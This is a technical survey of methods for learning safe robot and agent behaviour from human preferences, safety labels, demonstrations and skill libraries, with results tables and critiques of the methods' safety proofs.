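### One policy instead of two models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models, separates safety from helpfulness. As *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) describes the method, annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also label each response as safe or unsafe. The designer fits a reward model and a cost model to these judgements, then trains the policy to maximise the learned reward J_r while keeping the learned cost J_c below a limit b.

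A common way to enforce such a limit is to maximise

J_r − ν(J_c − b),

where ν, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. If the limit is 10, the current cost is 30 and the step size is 0.01, ν rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the agent meets the limit and falls when the agent has room to spare. The designer chooses an acceptable cost instead of a weight like the ω in reward combination, so changing the unit of the task reward doesn't change what counts as acceptable.

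Gong and colleagues doubt that this two-step approach suits robots. Fine-tuning usually treats a chatbot's response as a single decision, but a robot makes hundreds of decisions that affect one another, so errors in the two models can accumulate. Their alternative, PreSa, learns a policy directly. Annotators compare segments by task performance and label each one safe or unsafe, but don't have to compare degrees of harm.

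PreSa handles the comparisons with contrastive preference learning, which Safe-CPL also uses. For the safety labels, it scores each segment by how much more probable its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy that imitates all the recordings. Leaving out the discount factor,

score(τ) = β Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)), and P(safe) = σ(score(τ) − average score).

Training must keep the average probability of the correct label above a threshold δ, such as 90%. Suppose a safe segment scores 2 above average and an unsafe one scores 1 above average. The correct labels then have probabilities of 88% and 27%, which average 58%. Since this is below 90%, the multiplier rises, and training puts more weight on making the unsafe segment's actions less probable.

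The constraint thus applies to recorded segments, not directly to what the agent does. Gong and colleagues prove that the average will be similar on new segments, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. For 20,000 independent segments and 95% confidence, one part of the error is about 0.01, and the other depends on how flexible the policy is. They conclude that a policy will probably remain safe in use if it is safe on the data. But the proof covers only new segments from the same source as the recordings, and an agent that acts differently from those recordings will reach different states.

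PreSa was tested on 38 simulated tasks, with 10,000 labelled pairs for each. Normalised cost is defined differently here, as the cost divided by the permitted limit, so any value below 1 counts as safe. Each cell gives the average normalised reward and cost, and the number of tasks with a normalised cost below 1.

| Tasks | PreSa | Safe RLHF, adapted | Imitating safe segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21) | 0.25 / 1.23 / 15 | 0.32 / 1.70 / 8 | 0.38 / 1.34 / 10 |
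| BulletGym (8) | 0.41 / 0.81 / 7 | 0.59 / 1.49 / 2 | 0.53 / 2.11 / 2 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.32 / 0.51 / 9 | 0.37 / 1.25 / 1 | 0.10 / 0.17 / 9 |

PreSa stayed below the limit on 31 tasks, compared with 11 for Safe RLHF, but it earned less reward in all three groups. Its average cost in SafetyGym was above the limit. The version of Safe RLHF in this test used a different learning algorithm from the original, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original works for language models.

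Imitating only the safe segments succeeded on 21 tasks, which fits SAFER's warning about ignoring bad examples. Comparisons between unsafe segments also helped. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, PreSa's average cost in BulletGym rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and its reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05.

PreSa needs fairly accurate safety labels. When 30% of them were reversed, it exceeded the safety limit on two of four tasks. It stayed safe on all four when 30% of the preferences were reversed instead, although its reward fell on some.

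### Overall and separate judgements from real people

Gong and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether safety needs its own label. People watched pairs of simulated drives through an intersection or a U-turn. In separate sessions, they chose the drive that completed the task better, labelled each drive safe or unsafe, and chose the drive they preferred overall, considering both task performance and safety. Human evaluators then judged the trained agents without knowing which method had produced each drive.

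| Method | Feedback | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Task preferences and safety labels | 87% | 83% |
| Contrastive preference learning | Overall preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | Separate feedback | 70% | 55% |

Separate safety labels seemed to help PreSa, but the evidence is weak. PreSa beat learning from overall preferences by only about five drives in 60 (ten from each of three training runs per task), which could be chance. It also received more information, because each pair came with two safety labels as well as a preference.

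Safe RLHF did worse than the agent trained on overall preferences, even though it had separate safety feedback. How an algorithm uses safety labels can therefore matter more than whether it has them.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

People may find it easier to show safe behaviour than to label it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The method needs expert demonstrations and the reward for each task. It looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's and infers that the expert avoided it for safety. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already used this idea to find constraints that several tasks share.

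Suppose an expert drives from home to a shop by a slow road, although a track through a park would be faster. The algorithm can infer that the track is forbidden. But it could also explain the drive by forbidding every road the expert didn't use, which would make the constraint useless for other trips. If the expert takes one of those roads to a school, the algorithm learns that this road is allowed. Demonstrations of different tasks rule out constraints that are too strict.

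Training alternates between two steps. For each task, the algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalise these policies as much as possible without penalising the experts. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, this process eventually produces a constraint such that a policy obeying it earns at least as much reward as the expert and commits hardly any more violations.

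Recovering the exact constraint is much harder. The proof requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce each expert's reward. A grid with 100 squares and four actions would need 400 experts. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered the true constraint in some cases when the researchers restricted the forms the constraint could take. With neural networks, the method could still match the experts' safety and task performance.

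Like Safe-VPL, the method uses variation to find what stays the same, but it compares tasks rather than annotators. It can also wrongly infer a safety rule from a shared taste. If every demonstrator avoided the motorway because they disliked it, the algorithm would forbid motorways.

### What a reason adds to a preference

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, keep the comparison but record why the person made it. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

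1. A neural network learns a world model, a simulator that predicts what the agent would see after each action, from earlier recordings.
2. A person drives in this simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes some mistakes.
3. The person compares short clips of these drives, and a reward model learns from the answers.
4. The agent imagines many possible action sequences in the world model, carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

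For each pair of clips, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model's target is automatically a 100% preference for it. If both are safe, the person chooses between them, and the target for the chosen clip is 75%. If both are unsafe, the target is 50% for each.

These targets encode how strong each preference is, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 75% corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, while a target of 100% keeps pushing the utilities of safe and unsafe clips further apart. But the designer chooses the 75% figure, and the person supplies only the reason for the preference.

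Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety. The proof shows that, with these targets, a safety comparison changes an undecided model twice as much as an ordinary comparison does. This explains why the models tend to prioritize safety, but it gives no limit on how often the agent will do something unsafe.

The method was tested in a simulated car racing game, where driving on the grass counted as unsafe. After 500 answers from a real person, the agent spent significantly less time on the grass than the two agents that had learned from preferences alone. It also earned significantly less reward than the better of those two, because it slowed down for bends. Giving reasons increased the time per answer only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

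The agent never drove on real grass during training, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent did so for about 50,000 steps. However, training the world model required 600 recorded drives, including some with unsafe driving.

Reasons can also distinguish between hazards. In a version with potholes, lowering the target for potholes from 100% to 95% produced an agent that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the target for grass instead had the opposite effect. The hazards weren't always independent, though. When collisions with other cars had a low priority, they also pushed the agent's car into potholes.

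### Unforeseen hazards and personal taste

A written rule covers only the hazards its author foresaw. Ak, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) note in *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* that it is hard to list all possible failures in unstructured surroundings. They therefore add a new skill to the robot's library for each kind of failure, but someone has to recognise the failure first.

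Labels are more flexible than rules because an annotator can mark a dangerous action that nobody had anticipated. But labels, like overall preferences, cover only hazards that appear in the behaviour people see. Preferences therefore have less of an advantage over labels than over rules.

Preferences can still contain safety information that labels miss. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added other cars to the game, ordinary preferences also contributed to safety. People disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hadn't hit anything by the end. The safety question didn't capture this because it covered only what happened within the clip. A more careful question might have, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

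Overall preferences, however, mix safety with taste. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second person answer the same questions, and the two people disagreed on 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. This supports the assumption that people share a safety criterion and suggests that a separate safety question gives more consistent answers. But the comparison covers only two people and a simple racetrack, and it leaves out the many unclear clips that one or both of them skipped.

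Answers about safety need to be consistent because mistakes in them can make the agent unsafe. The racing agent still performed well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, it stopped driving safely once more than 15% of the answers were wrong.

| What people supply | Hazards it can miss | How taste can enter |
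|---|---|---|
| A written rule | Any that its author didn't foresee | Through the author's definition |
| Safe and unsafe labels | Any that are missing from the recordings or develop after a clip ends | Through borderline cases |
| Demonstrations and task rewards | Any that the experts had no reason to go near | Through habits that all experts share |
| Preferences with reasons | Any that are missing from the clips | Only with less weight than safety |
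| Overall preferences | Any that are missing from the clips or that other qualities outweigh | Through every choice |

A designer who already collects preferences therefore has good reason to ask about safety too, because the extra question takes little time and the ordinary preferences remain available. A rule can cover the known hazards from the start. Safe-VPL could also use the answers about safety, and its encoder would then not have to infer which judgements the annotators share. Lin and Brown's experiments don't include this version.

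## Which behaviour should people compare, and whose judgements should be used?

An agent can learn about safety from a comparison only if one segment is safer than the other and the annotator notices, so dataset designers have to choose segments and annotators carefully. Lin and Brown varied several of these choices in simulation, and in most cases poorer data harmed safety more than task performance.

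### Recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour

Lin and Brown trained an agent for each annotator goal and recorded everything it did during training. Training lasted 2 million steps in most environments and 5 million in Ant. In the first half, the agent earned only the personal reward, so it learned to pursue the goal regardless of safety. In the second half, it also received the penalty for unsafe steps. The recordings therefore include clumsy early attempts as well as skilful behaviour, both unsafe and safe.

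The recordings need to include both safe and unsafe behaviour. Safe recordings give the skills something safe to imitate, and people can only show through their labels that they object to danger if some recordings are unsafe. *SAFER* found that models trained only on good examples can still favour unsafe actions.

The mixture also determines how often a random pair contains one safe and one unsafe segment. If a share u of the segments is unsafe, the chance is 2u(1 − u). That is 50% when half the segments are unsafe and 18% when a tenth are. The shares probably differed widely between environments, since the agent trained on the task reward alone broke the safety rule far more often in HalfCheetah than in Reach. When unsafe segments are rare, annotators who compare random pairs waste most of their time on questions that have nothing to do with safety.

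### What the number of labels means for people

If each comparison took ten seconds, a thousand people could make Lin and Brown's 160,000 comparisons for two goals in about 27 minutes each, or the 320,000 for four goals in about 53 minutes each. A large annotation project could manage this, but it is far more than the 500 answers that Kazantzidis and colleagues collected from one person.

A goal with fewer preference sets might still contribute useful skills, at least when the data for another goal include plenty of examples of what everyone considers unsafe. In the imbalanced experiments, one goal had 10,000 sets and every other goal had 1,000, instead of the usual 5,000 each. Safe-VPL's average normalised reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. Safe-CPL's reward fell from 0.92 to 0.91 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04, mostly because of one uncertain result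 in HalfCheetah.

When Lin and Brown reduced the total number of sets, safety suffered most and task performance fell only slightly. A likely reason is that the high-level policy can learn from the new task's reward which skills are useful, and so avoid the poor ones, but it can't learn from that reward which skills are unsafe.

### Why one person should answer several questions

Safe-VPL's encoder needs several comparisons from the same annotator, normally 16 per preference set. When Lin and Brown tested smaller sets while keeping the total number of comparisons the same, safety became considerably worse and task performance changed less.

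Suppose a set holds only two comparisons, all four drives in them cross a wall, and the annotator picks the drive with the shorter crossing each time. The set has no comparison in which the annotator rejects even a short crossing in favour of a safe drive, so the model can treat short crossings as the annotator's goal and learn a skill that performs them. A larger set will probably include such comparisons.

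As a set of comparisons grows, the chance that none of them pairs a safe segment with an unsafe one falls quickly. The table is based on randomly chosen pairs.

| Comparisons in the set | Half of all segments unsafe | A tenth of all segments unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 4 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | Less than 0.01% | 4% |

Sets of 16 are therefore large enough when danger is common, but a designer with mostly safe recordings would need larger sets or would need to choose pairs deliberately. Comparisons between two unsafe segments improved PreSa's results, but PreSa also had separate safety labels that marked both segments as unacceptable.

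Each set of labels should reflect one goal, and this matters more than having each set come from one person. The same person may prefer fast drives on Monday, when they are late for work, and gentle ones on Sunday. Grouping labels by session would be safer than grouping them by person.

### Should everyone judge the same pairs?

In the main experiments, the simulated annotators for every goal labelled the same pairs. This is easy to simulate but wasteful with real people, because the designer would have to show each pair to several annotators without knowing in advance whose goals differ. Lin and Brown therefore also gave each goal its own pairs, keeping the total number of labels the same. The table shows the normalised cost.

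| Environment | Safe-VPL, same pairs | Safe-VPL, different pairs | Safe-CPL, same pairs | Safe-CPL, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.059 | 0.249 |
| Run | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Circle | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Ant | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Swimmer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

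Safe-VPL hardly changed, and the apparent rise in its average is mostly due to rounding. Safe-CPL's average cost rose about fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, while its reward stayed about the same. Its cost rose in five of six environments, so the change seems larger than the slight degradation Lin and Brown describe.

They don't explain the difference. Safe-CPL may learn to avoid an unsafe action mainly for the goals whose annotators judged it. When all goals share the same pairs, every goal's labels reject the same unsafe segments. Safe-VPL may depend less on shared pairs because its reward model scores all the recordings for every value of z. Whatever the cause, Safe-VPL looks like the better choice for a real crowd, where people will mostly judge different pairs.

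### Mistakes and larger crowds

Lin and Brown also flipped labels at random. As the share of flipped labels grew, the agents became less safe, but their task rewards hardly changed. This matches the results with fewer labels and smaller sets, and may have the same explanation.

Performance fell only modestly when the researchers added annotators with target speeds or directions at regular intervals within a fixed range. But these annotators all applied the same safety rule, so the experiment tested a greater variety of goals but not disagreement about danger. Lin and Brown expect larger real crowds to be more likely to include people with inconsistent safety criteria. They also note that how hard the encoder's task is depends on the number of distinct goals, which is often much smaller than the number of people.

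### Goals that cover the new tasks

Lin and Brown chose annotator goals at the edges of each range so that the skills could be combined to reach any goal in between. In Reach, for example, an agent that can move toward each of the four corners should be able to reach any point on the map.

The results for Ant are weaker evidence for this idea than they seem. Ant's reward is its speed in the target direction. At the speed limit, a skill that heads 45° away from the target still earns cos 45°, or 71%, of the best safe reward. The 40 test directions are 9° apart, so an agent that always used the nearest of the four annotated directions would earn about 90% on average. Safe-VPL's normalised reward was 0.90 with stored data and 0.94 with live interaction, so it may have done little more than pick the nearest direction.

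Run is a harder test because an agent that could move only at the two speeds the annotators asked for, 0 and 5, would earn 29% of the maximum reward per step when the target speed was 2.5. Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL had average normalised rewards of 0.95 and 0.97, which suggests they could also move at other speeds.

If the annotators' goals don't cover the new task, the agent has no suitable skill. For example, if Ant's annotators had wanted it to move only north or east, every skill would carry it away from a target in the south-west, and its best option would be to stand still. Lin and Brown suggest collecting feedback from more users and selecting data whose goals fit the new task. Selecting data this way requires knowing something about the task in advance, which limits a skill library's usefulness for tasks nobody anticipated.

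### Pairs that people can tell apart

Flipping preference labels at random is a crude model of human error because people make more mistakes when two segments are similar. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people compare clips of simulated robots and choose the one that better achieved an objective, such as running as fast as possible. People chose the wrong clip more often when the difference in true reward was smaller.

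A common way of choosing questions makes this problem worse. The algorithm trains several reward models and asks about the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Mu and colleagues show why it tends to select near-ties. Suppose every model estimates each segment's total reward with the same amount of random error. For small errors, the variance of the predicted preference P is proportional to

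(P(1 − P))².

This equals 0.0625 for two equally good segments and 0.002 for segments whose rewards differ by 3. The models' disagreement is therefore about 31 times as large for the tie, which is also the pair that people find hardest to judge. In practice, reward models also tend to disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, and asking people about that behaviour can be very useful. The proof leaves this out because it assumes equal errors everywhere.

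S-EPOA uses skills to find clearer questions. The agent first discovers skills without feedback, using an intrinsic reward. A network R(z) then estimates how much of the currently learned reward each skill collects. For two segments from skills z₀ and z₁, the algorithm computes

score = (1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) × (1 + disagreement),

with the difference and the disagreement both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A near-tie with a difference of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.9 scores 1.1 × 1.9 = 2.09. A clearer pair with values of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 1.7 × 1.5 = 2.55, so the algorithm asks about that one.

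The agent keeps training from the skill that scores best under the learned reward. This produces a policy for one task, and the other skills serve only to improve the questions.

Most tests used a simulated annotator that guesses whenever the total rewards of two trajectories are too close. In the hardest setting, "too close" meant a difference of less than 30% of the recent average reward. The table shows the share of questions the annotator could answer without guessing.

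| Task | Questions chosen by disagreement | Questions chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, run | 25% | 29% |

S-EPOA helped considerably with Cheetah and Walker but little with Quadruped. Even when answering S-EPOA's questions, the annotator guessed more than half the time. If half of those guesses were wrong, 26% to 36% of the labels were incorrect.

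S-EPOA earned more reward than the alternatives in most environments. Against SURF, which chooses questions by disagreement, S-EPOA scored 444 to 404 with 500 questions and 569 to 468 with 10,000. These gaps are uncertain, since in each case at least one method's standard deviation exceeded 100. Part of the advantage came from initial skill training, which improved results with either way of choosing questions. S-EPOA also learned faster when the annotator made no mistakes.

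The simulated test favours S-EPOA because the simulated annotator makes mistakes on exactly the questions S-EPOA is designed to avoid, so a test with real people is more informative. In the test by Mu and colleagues, people gave 20 labels in each of three runs per task, and their choices matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's questions. This is some direct evidence that the questions are easier, though the sample is small.

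The method can overlook comparisons that matter for safety, because R(z) measures differences in the reward learned so far. If the reward model hasn't yet learned that a hazard is bad, a safe skill and a dangerous one can have the same estimated reward. The algorithm then treats the pair as a near-tie and gives it a lower score, even though a person would easily see the difference. A designer could reserve some questions for pairs that differ in behaviour but not in estimated reward.

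### Spreading questions across categories

When people name behaviours instead of comparing them, randomly chosen segments can miss the behaviours that matter. In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery, only 15% of randomly chosen Quadruped segments and 2% of Hopper segments received relevant labels. At 2%, a budget of 1,400 labels would include only 28 relevant ones.

Hussonnois and colleagues use the category predictor, which also supplies part of the agent's reward, to choose better segments. The algorithm draws a large batch of segments, predicts each one's category and discards those predicted irrelevant. It then takes an equal quota from each remaining category, or as many as it can find if there are too few. With 140 questions per session and four relevant categories, the quota is 35.

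With this selection, more than half of the labels in every domain were relevant (79% in Walker). The labels were also spread more evenly across the categories, and the skills improved.

Because of the filter, annotators don't see useful behaviour that the predictor wrongly rejects, so they can't correct those errors. They do see unwanted behaviour that it misclassifies as running, and can mark it as irrelevant. Accepting dangerous behaviour is usually the worse error for safety, so these are the more important mistakes to catch, but annotators can catch them only if they know that a reckless run shouldn't count as running.

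### Do more categories make comparisons less useful?

Hussonnois and colleagues also argue that category labels cope better than preferences with many kinds of behaviour. Let |C| be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let p be the chance that a random segment is irrelevant. They assume that the relevant categories are equally common, so each has a chance of

q = (1 − p) / (|C| − 1).

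A category label is informative whenever the segment belongs to a relevant category, which has probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that a segment is irrelevant. For preferences, the algorithm first selects a category, such as running, and then draws two random segments. In the proof, the comparison is informative if one segment belongs to that category and the other doesn't. This has probability q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a segment belongs to the selected category, and it falls roughly as 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of categories. If half of all segments are irrelevant, the probability that a comparison is informative is 10.9% with five categories and 3.0% with seventeen, compared with 50% for a label in both cases.

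The calculation counts the relevant segment only if it comes first, so it is off by a factor of two, but it is otherwise correct. Its conclusion depends more on how the algorithm chooses pairs. If the algorithm used the category predictor to pick one segment that probably shows running and one that probably doesn't, the chance of an informative comparison would depend on the predictor's accuracy, not directly on |C|. Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery already uses such a predictor to choose segments for labelling, so comparing it with preference questions about random pairs is not a fair test of preferences.

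The proof also treats a comparison between two examples of running as uninformative. That is reasonable if the aim is to recognise running, but if one of the runs is reckless, this comparison may be the one needed to learn safety.

The labelling work can grow with the number of categories even if the chance of an informative label stays constant, because each label covers only one category. Even if all 1,400 labels were relevant, each category would get an average of 350 with four categories but only about 88 with sixteen.

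A simpler argument for category labels is that they can convey more information than preferences. Choosing one of five categories conveys up to 2.3 bits, and choosing one of seventeen up to 4.1, whereas a preference conveys at most one. The annotator also has to watch only one segment to give a label.

The experiments support the practical claim. The agent had to travel to different sectors of a circular room, with 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors serving as the wanted categories. The researchers adapted Human-aligned Skill Discovery, which uses preferences, to handle several categories, then compared 1,000 of its skills with 1,000 from the label-based method. With four or more categories, the preference-based skills covered the sectors much less well, while the label-based skills still covered them fairly evenly. But this is an easy case for labels because sectors have clear borders, unlike jogging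 and running.

The researchers also labelled 400 segments from a four-sector room themselves, which took about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because the researchers often accepted paths that ended just outside a target area. The same leniency would be more serious at the edge of a hazard.

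### When to ask the first question

Like Human-aligned Skill Discovery, S-EPOA lets the agent develop recognisable skills before anyone compares them. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) instead uses poor behaviour to prepare the reward model. It records 50,000 steps of random actions and gives every step the lowest possible reward, without asking anyone to judge them. The reward model learns from these scores, and the agent then trains briefly so that the first behaviour people are asked about differs from the random actions.

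Muslimani and Taylor added this preparation to four preference-based algorithms in nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made the results significantly worse. They also report success in a study with 16 people.

These tests measured task performance, and the assumption behind them may not suit safety. Random behaviour is usually bad at a task, but it isn't always dangerous. In HalfCheetah, it rarely breaks the speed limit. Giving all random behaviour the lowest reward would train the model to score slow movement poorly before it had any labels about speeding, and people's labels would then have to reverse part of that training.

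Asking too early can also use up the label budget before the skills are finished. In the locomotion experiments with category labels, question sessions began after 20,000 steps and recurred every 20,000 steps. With 140 questions per session, all 1,400 labels would be gone after 200,000 of the 2 million training steps. The agent would keep changing its skills for the remaining 90% of training without anyone judging the results. A designer who cares about safety should therefore save some questions for the finished skills, since later tasks will use those.

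## Do safe skills stay safe when combined for a new task?

Once the skills are finished, a high-level policy must learn when to use each one on a new task. It is trained on the task reward alone, which does not account for safety. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Lin and Brown describe the high-level policy as solving the task and the skills as providing the safety. Their experiments largely support this, but their proof that combined skills are safe covers fewer cases than it first appears to.

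### Training the high-level policy

In Lin and Brown's method, the low-level policy stays frozen, so the new task can't change the skills, and the high-level policy picks a new z at every step. Another network, Q(s,a), estimates how much task reward will follow from the resulting action. Training adjusts the high-level policy to minimise

L = −E[Q(s,a) + β log p(z)],

where E is an average over states. To reduce this loss, the algorithm works out how a small change in z would change the action and how the new action would change Q. It then moves z in the direction that raises Q.

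The term β log p(z) keeps z close to the prior, the distribution that the encoder's outputs had to stay near during skill training. This matters because the high-level policy searches the library for the skills that earn the most reward. Suppose 1% of the values of z produce a skill that speeds, and speeding earns extra reward. A skill drawn at random would be safe 99% of the time, but the high-level policy would learn to choose from the other 1%. Unsafe skills like these are most likely at values of z that rarely came up in skill training.

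If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the penalty for a given z is

(β/2)(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄²).

Moving one of the four numbers from 0 to 2 therefore adds a penalty of 2β. Lin and Brown set β to 1 when the agent learns from recorded data and to 0.01 when it practises the task, so the penalty is 2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

A large enough task reward could outweigh any such penalty, so the high-level policy's last layer also limits each number to within three standard deviations of the prior's mean. About 99% of the values that the prior would produce fall in this range. But the limit applies to each number separately, so only the penalty discourages unlikely combinations, such as all four numbers being at 3. Fewer than one in three million draws from the prior would be that far from the centre.

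When Lin and Brown varied β from 0 to 10, larger values made the agents slightly safer but reduced their task reward somewhat. Even with smaller values, the agents remained much safer than agents trained on the task reward alone. A poor choice of β therefore does less harm than a poor choice of ω in reward combination, because an agent with β = 0 still has to act through the learned skills, while an agent with ω = 0 has no information about safety.

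### Learning a new task from recordings

If the agent can't practise the new task, it has to learn from stored steps, to which the designer adds the new task's reward. Since Q may be badly wrong about actions that nobody recorded, Lin and Brown add an imitation term:

L = −E[Q(s,a) + β log p(z) − β_BC ‖a − a_rec‖²].

Here a_rec is the recorded action, and the last term penalises the agent for actions far from it. In the published formula this term has a plus sign, which would reward the agent for moving away from the recordings. The minus sign used here matches the purpose Lin and Brown state.

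The imitation term isn't a safety measure, because the recordings contain many unsafe actions. It can push the agent towards a dangerous acceleration, but the agent can only take actions that its skills allow.

Lin and Brown chose the weight β_BC separately for each environment from the values 1, 20, 200 and 2,000. They don't say what they based the choice on. If they looked at the safety cost, they used information a designer wouldn't have on a new task.

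### Results in the six environments

The table shows how the combined skills performed in the environments from the reward-combination experiments. Each cell gives normalised reward and then normalised cost.

| Environment | Task reward only, recorded data | Safe-VPL, recorded data | Safe-CPL, recorded data | Safe-VPL, live practice | Safe-CPL, live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 / 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.166 | 0.98 / 0.069 | 0.91 / 0.124 | 0.90 / 0.074 |
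| Run | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.95 / 0.000 | 0.97 / 0.000 | 1.00 / 0.000 | 0.99 / 0.000 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1.000 | 0.90 / 0.000 | 0.91 / 0.000 | 0.97 / 0.000 | 0.94 / 0.000 |
| Ant | 1.23 / 1.000 | 0.90 / 0.001 | 0.76 / 0.007 | 0.94 / 0.001 | 0.88 / 0.028 |
| Swimmer | 2.39 / 1.000 | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.99 / 0.005 | 0.92 / 0.001 | 1.00 / 0.022 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.85 / 1.000 | 0.96 / 0.004 | 0.92 / 0.018 | 0.96 / 0.004 | 0.89 / 0.003 |
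| Average | 1.46 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.02 |

With recorded data, both methods removed at least 97% of the violations on average and kept more than 90% of the oracle's reward. In Ant, for example, the agent trained on the task reward alone committed 488 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 0.6 for Safe-VPL and 3.5 for Safe-CPL.

Nearly all of Safe-VPL's average cost comes from Reach, where six hazards appear in new places in every episode. Its average cost in the other five environments was 0.001. Reach is hard for other methods too, and even the oracle had a cost of 0.038 there. But reward combination at equal weights had a cost of 0.101 there, lower than Safe-VPL's, though it also earned less reward.

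Safe-CPL's weakest result was a reward of 0.76 in Ant, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over three training runs. Live practice raised the reward to 0.88.

Practice also roughly quadrupled Safe-CPL's cost in Ant and Swimmer, though the costs remained low. This may be partly because the much smaller penalty on z gives the high-level policy more freedom to find the few flawed skills that earn reward. Other differences between the two settings could also explain the increase.

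With live practice, Safe-VPL had the same averages as the baseline that learned from safety-only labels, 0.95 and 0.02. This is a good result because Safe-VPL had to learn what was unsafe from labels that mixed safety with personal goals. With recorded data, the safety-only baseline did better on both measures.

### Crowds with a dominant goal

A dominant goal barely affected the skill-based agents' average results with either recorded data or live practice. With live practice, Safe-VPL's reward fell from 0.95 to 0.93, Safe-CPL's stayed at 0.92, and both agents' costs rose from 0.02 to 0.03.

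The likely reason is the high-level policy, which chooses skills based on the new task's reward. In the skill-based method, the majority only influences how well the agent learns each skill, whereas in reward combination the majority's goal becomes part of the reward for every new task.

Two results were worse than the averages suggest. In Ant with live practice, Safe-VPL's reward fell from 0.93 to 0.81. In HalfCheetah with recorded data, Safe-CPL's cost rose from 0.026 to 0.136, or roughly 95 unsafe steps per episode. The second result varied widely between training runs and didn't recur with live practice, where the cost was 0.002. One unusual run may therefore explain it.

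### The proof that combinations are safe

Lin and Brown also give a theoretical reason to expect these results. Their proof has three steps:

1. For every z, the learned reward ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. This follows if all annotators do so and the algorithm has unlimited labels.
2. A skill that is optimal for such a reward produces only safe behaviour, provided that safe behaviour is possible.
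3. Any behaviour of the combined agent consists of stretches produced by individual skills. If no stretch contains an unsafe state-action pair, the whole can't contain one either.

The first step depends on the large penalty K, which the experiments didn't use. The second step also has a problem when outcomes depend on chance, because a ranking doesn't determine how much worse an unsafe trajectory is.

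Suppose a learned reward gives 5 to a safe slow drive, 10 to a safe fast drive and 4 to a crash. Both safe drives get more than the crash, as the proof requires. But if driving fast leads to a crash 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. That is more than the 5 for driving slowly, so an optimal agent would drive fast. The argument therefore holds only where the agent can predict the outcome of its actions, or where the learned reward separates safe from unsafe behaviour by a wide enough margin.

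### Handing over at speed

The third step relies on each stretch being safe wherever it begins. A skill usually begins in states that suit it, but after a switch it has to start from wherever the previous skill left the agent.

For example, a car that can change its speed by at most 1 unit per step might be travelling at speed 4, 7 units from a wall. If it brakes now, it moves 3, 2 and 1 units in the next three steps and stops 1 unit short of the wall. The fast skill has learned to brake at this point, but the high-level policy switches to a slow skill. The slow skill has only approached walls at low speed, so it coasts for one more step. The car is now 3 units from the wall and needs 6 to stop. No skill can keep it from crossing the wall within two steps, although it hasn't yet done anything that counts as unsafe.

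*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it isn't a violation itself but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem using the viability kernel, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. An agent that only avoids failure one step at a time can leave this set without detecting it, and it will then fail within a finite time.

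The gap in the proof is easy to close for perfect skills. If the fast skill was going to stay safe, a safe continuation exists at the switch. A slow skill that is optimal in every state, including states it would never reach by itself, would take that continuation or another safe one. The next state would then have a safe continuation too, so the same argument applies at every later switch.

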